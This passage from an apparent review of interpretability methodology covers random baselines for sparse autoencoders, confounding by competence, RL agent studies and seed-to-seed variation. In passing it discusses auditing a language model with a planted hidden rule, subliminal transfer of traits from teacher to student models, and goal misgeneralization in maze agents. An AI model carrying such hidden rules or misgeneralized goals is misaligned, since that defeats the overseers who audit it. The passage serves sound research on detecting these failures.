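Researchers can also design a control around a shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so knowing the position helps equally with the shuffled and real labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control, so position alone does not explain their success. Their average lead was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

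### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs raise the same question on a larger scale, because they produce tens of thousands of features and researchers usually rely on another language model to judge them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

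- the normal trained model;
- a version with all weights replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared.

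The evaluation used 100 features sampled from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of it. The model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge which markings were correct. This test, called fuzzing, gives a high score when an explanation predicts where its feature is active.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. On measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, the random models were also closer to the trained one than to the control. The results held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the SAEs' size and sparsity.

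The random models score well largely because their typical feature responds to one token, such as "trainers", "Fest" or "Stark", wherever it appears, which makes it easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only one or a few. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, but not in the random models. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations, such as one for economic development and business. An average score does not separate these features from the single-token ones.

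Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still learn more from trained models than from random ones. An SAE may even describe the random network correctly, because that network does pass on the identity of each word. Their result counts against citing a high average score as proof that an SAE has found learned computation. The result comes from one family of models and one main source of text, and they repeated the measurements with several random seeds only for the smallest model.

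Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, and found larger differences. They trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-1B and on the same layer before the model had any training. The SAEs from the trained model did significantly better on most tests. These included sparse probing, which checks whether single features match concepts such as a person's profession, and a test of whether deleting a few features can remove an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier. On sparse probing, the untrained model's SAEs did about as well as, or worse than, reading the activations directly.

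The two studies agree more than their main claims suggest. In *SAEBench* too, the trained network's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the random network's on automated interpretability, even with a different scoring method. The gaps were larger on tests with known right answers, which Heap and colleagues did not use. Automated explanation scores are therefore poor at separating trained networks from random ones, and tests against labelled concepts are better.

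Even on labelled concepts, though, plain probes without an SAE did well on a random network, scoring 84% on its activations and 94% on the trained model's. Comparing the 94% only with guessing would make training seem to have added far more than ten points.

On one test in *SAEBench*, the random model's SAEs scored higher than the trained model's. The test deletes the features linked to one category and checks that only the probe for that category gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because the score measures changes in accuracy and the random model's probes started from a lower accuracy. They designed the tests to compare SAEs on the same model, and scores from different models also reflect differences in the models' competence.

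The choice of random weights may also have widened the gaps. *SAEBench* used the model's weights from before training, which can differ greatly in scale from trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that random weights gave results closer to the trained model's when they matched the trained weights' scale. Some of the apparent effect of learning could therefore be due to the scale of the weights.

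### Sparse autoencoders with random features

A random network tests whether the language model's training matters. The SAE's own training can be tested separately, by leaving the language model alone and randomising part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with three baselines. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. One baseline freezes the decoder at random directions and another freezes the encoder at random weights, while the rest of the SAE trains normally. The third, "soft-frozen", lets each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

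They trained these on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, with 73,728 features per SAE, and checked other layers and another model. The results for four standard tests were as follows:

- **Reconstruction.** One type of normal SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the frozen decoder 58% and the frozen encoder 60%.
- **Automated interpretability.** Another type scored 0.90 when trained normally and 0.88 when soft-frozen. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.
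- **Sparse probing.** With a single feature per concept, a normal SAE and one with a frozen decoder both reached 0.70, and a frozen encoder reached 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50.
- **Causal editing.** This tests whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still believing that Parisians speak French. Normal SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, soft-frozen ones up to 0.78, frozen decoders 0.57 to 0.62 and a frozen encoder 0.63.

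Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, so the tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence for this is strong in the case of sparse probing. Some of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance, so choosing the best one gives a good score even if the directions are random.

For the other tests, the conclusion depends mostly on the soft-frozen baseline, which is much less random than its name suggests. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to about 37 degrees from where it started. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A feature that starts out unrelated to a concept can therefore turn until its cosine similarity to that concept is about 0.6, which is a lot of learning. The strictly frozen versions,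 which cannot do this, fell well short on reconstruction and causal editing. Those two tests therefore do detect learning, though they may not detect learning beyond what the soft-frozen baseline allows.

A second experiment addresses the question more directly by using artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others recovered three out of 3,200. An SAE can therefore reconstruct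 activations well while finding almost none of the true features, at least when features occur independently of each other, as they did here but do not in real networks.

A proper null distribution can take a lot of compute. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one high-end GPU, so the 20 null runs needed for p < 0.05 would take ten days for a single layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that null models take little compute, which is true of probes but not of SAEs like these.

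### Several explanations for one network

Random baselines address only some of the ways an explanation can go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four:

- **Estimation error**, where the result would change with another sample, seed or setting, or where researchers fail to correct for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification**, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, such as a linear description of something that is not linear.
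- **Non-identifiability**, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Estimand/claim mismatch**, where researchers measure one thing and claim another.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and null models help with much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and a small example shows why. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B. It outputs 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher looks for the circuit responsible by setting everything outside a candidate circuit to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all pass.

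Further interventions can distinguish between the A-only circuit, the B-only circuit and the circuit with both nodes. If the researcher forces A to 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input. The B-only explanation treats A as irrelevant, so it wrongly predicts an output of 0 when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size. Comparing the circuits with random networks doesn't help either, because all three reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

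In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations. The paper recommends that researchers who cannot separate them report every explanation that fits, instead of only the one their method happened to return. This seems right, although for most methods it would require a search that researchers don't currently do.

For some purposes, an explanation need only be useful, and it doesn't matter if another would have served as well. But someone who believed the A-only explanation and disabled A to stop the behaviour would find that the behaviour continued through B.

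### Competence as a confounder of the comparison

A trained network differs from a random one in the mechanism under study, and it is also far more competent. If researchers claim only that training affects a tool's score, competence is a mediator and they don't need to adjust for it. But they usually want to make the narrower claim that the tool detected a particular mechanism. Competence then confounds the comparison, because training produces both competence and the mechanism, and competence can raise the tool's score without the mechanism.

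If a researcher applies the logit lens to a language model with a planted rule about which cars to buy, and to a copy with random weights, the copy's readout will be gibberish, while the trained model's will contain sensible words about cars. An investigator will probably guess more of the rule from those words, even if they only reflect the question the model was asked. In that case, the logit lens beats its null model without having detected the rule. A better null would be the same model before anyone planted the rule, because it is about as fluent and has no rule to find.

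In one experiment, Yona and Greenfeld compared saliency maps from two equally accurate networks. They took pictures of digits and added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each. They trained one network to name the digit and the other to name the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy. On the same pictures, the maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. Neither the pictures nor the networks' accuracy can explain that difference, so it provides much better evidence than any comparison with random weights that the maps reflect what each network learned.

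## Agents trained on more levels, harder levels or for longer

A random network and a trained one differ in everything that training changes. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, allows finer comparisons. Researchers can train an agent on more game levels, which widens its data coverage, or on harder ones. They can also stop training early and study a less competent agent. If an interpretability method works in one of these conditions and fails in another, its success depends partly on the agent.

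These conditions rarely change one at a time, because coverage and difficulty also affect how well the agent plays. Competence also depends heavily on the levels used to measure it. In one experiment in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents met the same levels in the same order every time and had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers switched to randomly chosen levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

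### More levels: the CoinRun experiment

*Understanding RL Vision* tested whether coverage affects interpretability. The researchers trained two CoinRun agents at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They measured every agent's success on 10,000 levels drawn from its training set and on 10,000 unseen ones.

Their interpretability method used attribution to score how much each part of one middle layer contributed to the agent's estimate of its chances of success, at a few thousand moments of play. It then compressed these scores into eight "features", each a direction in the layer's activations, and displayed them as colours over a recording of the game. In a good case, one colour marks buzzsaws and another marks coins. Two researchers independently rated every agent's features without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. A feature rated well if it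 consistently highlighted the same kind of object and its effect on the agent's estimate made sense.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels | Interpretable features (mean of four scores) | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 20% | 3.75–52.5% |
| 300 | 99.84% | 67.3% | 13% | 6.25–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.69% | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21.25% |
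| 3,000 | 99.56% | 90.1% | 35% | 23.75–45% |
| 10,000 | 99.43% | 97.5% | 68% | 53.75–90% |
| 30,000 | 99.53% | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.47% | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96.25% |

The share of interpretable features rose from 14% for agents trained on 1,000 levels to 85% for those trained on 30,000. Success on the training levels hardly changed, and if anything fell slightly. Measuring competence only on those levels would have made the most competent agents appear the least interpretable.

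### Coverage or competence?

Across the seven settings, success on unseen levels has a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of the number of training levels. The share of interpretable features has a correlation of 0.93 with that logarithm and 0.91 with success on unseen levels. With only seven points, the difference between 0.93 and 0.91 is too small to be meaningful, so the data fit the idea that broad training makes features interpretable about as well as they fit the idea that competence does.

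In some rows of the table, competence and interpretability do not seem to rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points, but the features became no more interpretable. Between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, success rose by only about one point, while the share of interpretable features rose by 17 points. The second comparison depends on the scale, however, because the failure rate on unseen levels roughly halved, from 2.5% to 1.2%, which could equally be called a large gain in competence.

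The paired training runs also allow a comparison between agents with similar coverage, because both agents in a pair trained on the same number of levels. The agent that did better on unseen levels had the more interpretable features in three of the seven pairs and the less interpretable features in the other four, which is about what chance would produce. However, the agents in a pair never differed by more than 2.3 points in success, so the comparison was unlikely to detect an effect.

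A better test would be to train an agent on 100,000 levels and stop when it completes 74% of unseen levels, the same rate as the fully trained agents that had 1,000 levels. If its features were much clearer than theirs, the number of training levels would affect clarity beyond its effect on competence.

The researchers chose the number of levels, so the table estimates the total effect of coverage without needing an adjustment for competence. They suggest that diverse levels lead to interpretable features because an agent cannot memorise so many levels and has to learn features that generalise to new ones. If so, competence on unseen levels mediates the effect.

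A general feature, such as one that responds to buzzsaws anywhere on the screen, may instead cause both the agent's success on new levels and the high score from the raters. Competence would then be a result of the features rather than their cause. Adjusting for competence would still distort the estimate, because competence would carry information about the features. But raising competence by some other route would make agents more interpretable only if competence is itself a cause.

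### What the raters scored

The two raters often disagreed. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one rater scored 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. Across all 14 agents, their scores differed by an average of 17 percentage points. But both raters scored a larger share of features as interpretable in the agents trained on more levels. One rater's average was 22% for agents trained on 1,000 levels or fewer and 83% for those trained on 10,000 or more. The other's averages were 10% and 75%.

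The researchers admit two other flaws. The blinding was incomplete because the raters could see graphs of each agent's estimated chances, which are suspiciously smooth when an agent has memorised its levels. The researchers also found the scoring tedious and stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate a trend. They describe the results as "primarily illustrative". The incomplete blinding seems the more serious problem, since it could have pushed both raters in the direction they expected.

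The scoring rule also makes the ratings poor evidence of how faithfully the method describes an agent's features, though they are reasonable evidence of how recognisable those features are. Raters marked a feature down if it made background objects relevant to success. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and its features focused on background objects, which may have served as landmarks. If so, the tool received a low score for accurately describing an agent that played from memory. A tool that outlined buzzsaws regardless of what the agent was doing would have scored well.

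Comparing agents on a single layer may add to the problem. The researchers found interpretable features mainly in the third of five convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns). They chose to use five such layers instead of twelve, which concentrated the object-detecting features in one layer. Agents with narrower training may have had their clearest features in a different layer.

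### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis based on these results. It holds that agents usually develop interpretable features at a particular level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if their training data varies enough at that level. The "only if" half rests on the argument about memorisation. They hold the "if" half less strictly, because a feature must also be relevant to the task before an agent will learn it.

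The hypothesis mentions levels of abstraction because of a pattern within their main agent. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the features in the earliest layers seemed to be memorised combinations of colours. It also has only a few rules, and the features in the late layers were mixtures of objects that were hard to describe. This pattern fits the hypothesis but isn't an independent test, because the hypothesis was based on it.

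The researchers tried to test the hypothesis at the visual level with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image of random noise until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. On CoinRun agents this produced only featureless clouds of colour. They retrained the agent with randomly generated characters and objects, and also tried adding noise to the images, but the clouds remained. They suggest that an agent can still play the altered game by picking out small groups of pixels, so diversity may have to be judged by what the task demands. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure could mean that the diversity was of the wrong kind. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

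Later evidence is mostly indirect. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, studied networks trained to predict the reward in CoinRun. The networks had low test error, but interpretability tools indicated that they did not adequately represent the relevant features, and they predicted rewards badly in unfamiliar situations. In one test, Filan repeatedly adjusted the pixels of edited images to raise the predicted reward. After 128 steps, the prediction had risen from 9.8 to 1,217, and the images were almost entirely random-looking pixels.

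These networks seem to perform well on ordinary test data without having the features one would expect. This is some evidence that competence is not enough for interpretability. It is weaker evidence about diversity, since predicting rewards may require less understanding of the game than playing it does. Filan also could not tell clearly from the tools what the networks were computing instead, so the features may exist in a form the tools cannot detect.

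### Longer training: planning in Sokoban

Researchers can also vary competence by examining an agent at different points in its training. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies whether an agent plans ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

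The agent's network keeps a grid of activations that matches the 8-by-8 board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never". At the best layer, a probe given only one square's activations predicted box pushes with an average F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines how many cases a probe finds with how often it is right, and a perfect score is 1. A control probe given only the contents of that square scored 0.25.

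The control is weaker than it looks because a single square of the board cannot reveal a route, while the network's activations for that square may already contain information from the whole board. When both probes were given a three-by-three patch of squares, the control's score rose to 0.52 and that of the probe on activations only to 0.95. A network with the same architecture and random weights would be a more demanding control, since it also mixes information from different squares.

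Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the agent stores a list of its next ten moves. These probes did only somewhat better than a control, despite having 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not plan in that way.

To test whether the agent uses the plans they decoded, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with vectors of similar size from randomly initialised probes.

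| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often succeeded about 30% of the time, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it. The trained probe's 56.2% for box routes in the first layer is only about 25 points better than random. The results for the agent's own route are much stronger. In another experiment, the agent failed all 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor, but adding the right directions to its activations enabled it to solve levels of this kind, an improvement that random disruption would be unlikely to produce.

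Bush and colleagues then took a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each, they measured how well probes could decode the plans, and how many extra levels the agent solved when it had to stand still for five steps before moving. Standing still gives the network more time to compute, which should help an agent that plans. The two measures rose together, which the researchers took as further evidence that the agent uses the decoded plans.

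This is the weakest part of their evidence, because many things improve together early in training, so almost any skill the agent was acquiring would correlate with the probe's score. Competence also affects the score directly, because the probe predicts what the agent will do, and an agent that wanders at random is hard to predict from any activations. A lower score at an early checkpoint could therefore mean that the agent has no plan, or that it doesn't yet carry out the plans it has.

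They partly address this by measuring how much the decoded plan improves while the agent stands still. Each checkpoint then serves as its own baseline, so general differences in predictability matter less. Checkpoints whose plans improved more also tended to gain more extra levels. But some third change during training could still have caused both improvements.

Testing a single trained agent with fixed weights rules out the training seed and the amount of training as explanations for differences in its performance. Bush and colleagues made levels in which the agent has to notice a box at the far end of a corridor before blocking the entrance, and varied the corridor's length from 2 to 14 squares. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps with the shortest corridor and three with the longest. This is what one would expect if the agent searches backwards from the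 end of the corridor, as the decoded plans also appear to show.

The method also worked on a less competent agent, which had one main layer instead of three and solved 84.9% of unseen levels after 100 million steps. Probes still decoded its plans far better than the control did, and interventions on its own route still succeeded, so the method evidently doesn't require a near-perfect player. However, Bush and colleagues chose this type of agent because earlier work had found that it behaves as if it plans. Sokoban also suits backward search unusually well because the targets are obvious starting points. Their success rate may not carry over to agents or games chosen without such evidence.

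### Harder grids

Another way to vary performance is to make the task harder while keeping the agent fixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written out as text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like. The agent chose a smaller share of optimal moves as the grids grew larger or had more walls. The share fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the most maze-like ones.

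Arghal and colleagues treat competence as a confounder. An agent that fails to reach a goal may not have that goal, or it may be pursuing the goal but be mistaken about where things are. To tell these cases apart, they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, then calculated the best moves on the decoded grid.

| Grid size | Moves that are optimal on the real grid | Moves that are optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that are optimal on the decoded map |
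|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Decoding accuracy does not clearly depend on either difficulty or the agent's competence. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly overall, with a peak of 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, although the agent did best on the smallest grids. The peak may arise because Arghal and colleagues trained one probe on all grid sizes, padding the smaller grids. Separate probes for each size did better on the small grids and about as well on the rest.

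The probe's accuracy in finding the exact squares of the agent and the goal did fall steadily as the grids grew. Larger grids are harder and the agent is less competent on them, so comparing sizes with a single agent cannot show which of the two explains the fall. The probe's own task also gets harder, from picking one square out of 49 in the smallest grids to one out of 225 in the largest, so its accuracy would probably fall even if the model represented every grid equally well. It would be more informative to hold grid size and wall density fixed and compare the probe's accuracy on grids where the agent does better with its accuracy on grids where the agent does worse.

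The last column of the table is the main evidence that the agent's mistakes come from a faulty map. On average, 57.9% of its mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map. But a mistaken move can be optimal on a wrong map by luck. In an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, while in a maze usually only one is. Luck should therefore matter most in open grids, and the share of mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map falls from 88.4% in the most open grids where the agent made mistakes to 37.4% in mazes. To separate the map's contribution from luck, one could repeat the calculation with maps containing random errors of the same size.

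At every grid size, the real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. If the decoded map showed what the agent believed, it should have predicted them better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent represents positions only vaguely, so choosing one square for each loses information. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. That comparison favours the maps, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal.

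Their interventions controlled for competence more carefully. They patched activations between pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. They kept only pairs whose optimal moves differed and where the model had chosen an optimal move on both grids, so a failure to find the goal could not explain the results. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers changed it at some positions in the text, including the description of the grid. But replacing every layer's activations there is close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about how the model chooses its moves. The probes may have decoded information that the model does not use where they read it.

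Arghal and colleagues also show how to vary an environment without varying its difficulty. They rotated or reflected grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which leaves the length of the shortest path unchanged. The agent's performance did not differ significantly in any of these comparisons. These pairs would also usefully test an interpretability method, because difficulty could not explain a change in the method's accuracy between a grid and its mirror image.

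### Intervening on the environment

Researchers can also change one cue and leave the rest of the environment unchanged. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. For agent A, the floor type (grass or sand) always indicated which end held the reward. Agent B trained on every combination of floor type and reward location.

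In mazes where the floor and the reward matched, both agents chose the correct end at least 98.7% of the time. Déletang and colleagues then moved the reward at random without changing the floor. Agent B still found it 99.6% of the time, but agent A's success fell to about 50%. When they changed the floor instead, agent A followed the floor about 99% of the time and agent B ignored it.

They calculated these effects with the standardisation formula, averaging over types of floor instead of levels of difficulty. Half of the combinations of floor and reward location never occur in agent A's training mazes, so positivity fails. Observing the agent for longer in these mazes would not supply the missing probabilities, but moving the reward creates the missing combinations.

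The study used no interpretability tools, but its agents would make a good test for one. They perform almost equally well in the original mazes, so competence there cannot explain a difference in their internals. A tool applied to those internals in the same mazes should show that agent A relies on the floor and agent B on the reward. If it shows that both rely on the reward, its output probably describes the task rather than the agents.

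Another experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows how probes can mislead. A tile at the start of a corridor told the agent which way to turn at the end, and the agent could see only the squares next to it. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both nearly always turned the correct way. The agent without memory did this by following the wall on the correct side to the end. When the researchers pushed the agents to the opposite wall, the one with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time, while the one without succeeded at most 10.7% of the time.

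Halfway down the corridor, a probe on the second agent's activations could probably decode what the first tile was, because the agent can see which wall it is next to. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent remembers the tile, although it has no memory. The push breaks the link between the tile and the wall, so after it a probe could decode the tile only if the agent remembered it.

Narrow test data can hide a difference in competence too. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with rewards anywhere in a square room and another with rewards only in the southern part. With the reward in the south, they scored 98.8% and 96.5%. With the reward in the north, the first agent still collected it 98.5% of the time, but the second did so only 23% of the time. Two agents that a researcher has matched for competence on one test may therefore perform very differently on another.

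Correlated cues can also confound an interpretability tool directly. In CoinRun, the coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. *Understanding RL Vision* gives the example of an agent whose estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The agent would behave the same on ordinary levels, but attribution to the wall would be positive in the first case and negative in the second. Levels with the coin somewhere else, like those that Langosco and colleagues used, would distinguish the two cases.

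Adding a cue is sometimes a useful intervention. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids that had no door. The language model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. A tool tested only on grids without keys could not have detected this tendency.

All of these tests require someone to guess which cue to change. Déletang and colleagues warn that identifying the misleading cue can be much harder than showing that something is wrong. An interpretability tool could help by suggesting cues that nobody had thought of, even if its explanations were unreliable. The experimenter could test each suggestion by changing the environment, and the result would not depend on the tool being right.

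## The same training repeated with different random seeds

The CoinRun experiment in *Understanding RL Vision* had two agents for each number of training levels. Two agents give only a rough idea of how much the results vary across repeats of the same training, and many interpretability studies look at just one. According to *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

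"Repeating the experiment" can mean several things, because chance enters an interpretability study in at least four places.

| Source of randomness | What changes between repeats | What the repeats test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's training seed | The agent's initial weights, the order of its data and sometimes its training levels | Whether a finding holds for the training method or only for one agent |
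| The tool's training seed | The initial weights of the SAE, probe or activation oracle | Whether another copy of the tool would give the same result for the same agent |
| The sample of inputs | The prompts, passages or game episodes | Whether the finding holds for other inputs of the same kind |
| The investigator's run | A language model's sampled answers or a person's judgement | Whether the same evidence leads to the same conclusion again |

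A paper that reports "five seeds" may have varied only some of the sources of randomness. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies how a student model picks up a trait from data that a teacher model generated. It reports that the five seeds changed the student's starting point and the order of its data, but that every run for a given trait used the same teacher-generated dataset. Its confidence intervals therefore don't include any variation that a new dataset would cause.

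### Why thousands of inputs can be a sample of one

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a tool works on agents produced by a certain training method. Write the tool's score on input j of agent i as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average over all the agents the method could produce, aᵢ is agent i's departure from that average, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation between inputs. With k agents and n inputs for each, the variance of the mean score is

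σₐ²/k + σₑ²/(kn).

Adding inputs reduces only the error that comes from variation between inputs. If the standard deviation of scores is 10 points between agents and 40 points between inputs, then 10,000 inputs from a single agent give a standard error of about 10 points. Using 100 inputs from each of five agents reduces it to 4.8 points, with a twentieth as many inputs.

The researcher with one agent probably wouldn't notice the problem. They can't estimate σₐ from a single agent, so the usual calculation would use only the variation between inputs and give a standard error of 0.4 points. That figure is correct for the tool's average score on this agent, but far too small for a claim about the training method.

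### An effect that changed sign

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested whether the content of the reasoning a language model writes before answering influenced its decisions. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, while neutral filler of matching length changed 40.3%. The 12.6-percentage-point gap suggests that the content of the first half mattered.

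They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with two different rewards, three times each, and measured the same gap.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Correct decisions, with a bonus for depending on the reasoning | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

All six results are statistically significant if the test treats each decision as a separate observation. A researcher with only the second run of the first reward would have reported, with p = 0.0015, that half the real reasoning disrupts decisions more than filler does. The third run would have supported the opposite conclusion with an even smaller p-value. A 95% confidence interval based on the three runs is about −20 to +26 points.

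The comparison between rewards is just as fragile. With only one model per reward, the bonus would have looked better in six of the nine possible pairings, worse in two and equal in one. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run as the unit of inference, and conclude that the variation between runs is larger than the difference between rewards. Their test edits written reasoning rather than activations, but a study of activations with one run per reward would have the same weakness.

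### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agents ran past the coin, also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, these agents generally went for the gem. They seemed to have learned to pursue the goal's colour and ignore its shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first noticed a flaw in the original test, which was that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution hid the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut the training time per agent from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. Their first agent still preferred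 the yellow gem.

They then trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the seed, which set both the initial weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents still navigated well, so a loss of competence does not explain the split.

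The likely reason is that the agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and training does little to favor one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel will tend to overlook a green line and go to the gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents against a black background and had them choose between a red line and a green line, roughly half preferred each. Those preferences accounted for 56% of the variation in how the agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

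However, the channels probably don't fully explain the differences between agents. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to agree, but about half chose a yellow line and the rest a red gem, and the researchers could not explain the split.

Someone who had interpreted only the first agent would have concluded that this training teaches agents to value colour over shape. They might even have used an interpretability tool to trace the agent's choice to a detector for red light, and that could be a correct description of that agent. A colleague studying another agent trained the same way could have found a detector for green light and reported, also correctly, that the agent prefers a green line to a yellow gem. Neither could have discovered from a single agent that the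 colour channel an agent relies on is largely arbitrary.

The differences between seeds became obvious only when the researchers changed the colour of the line. More seeds alone would not have revealed them, because the original preference for the gem had appeared in several training runs and most of the 100 new agents shared it when the line was red.

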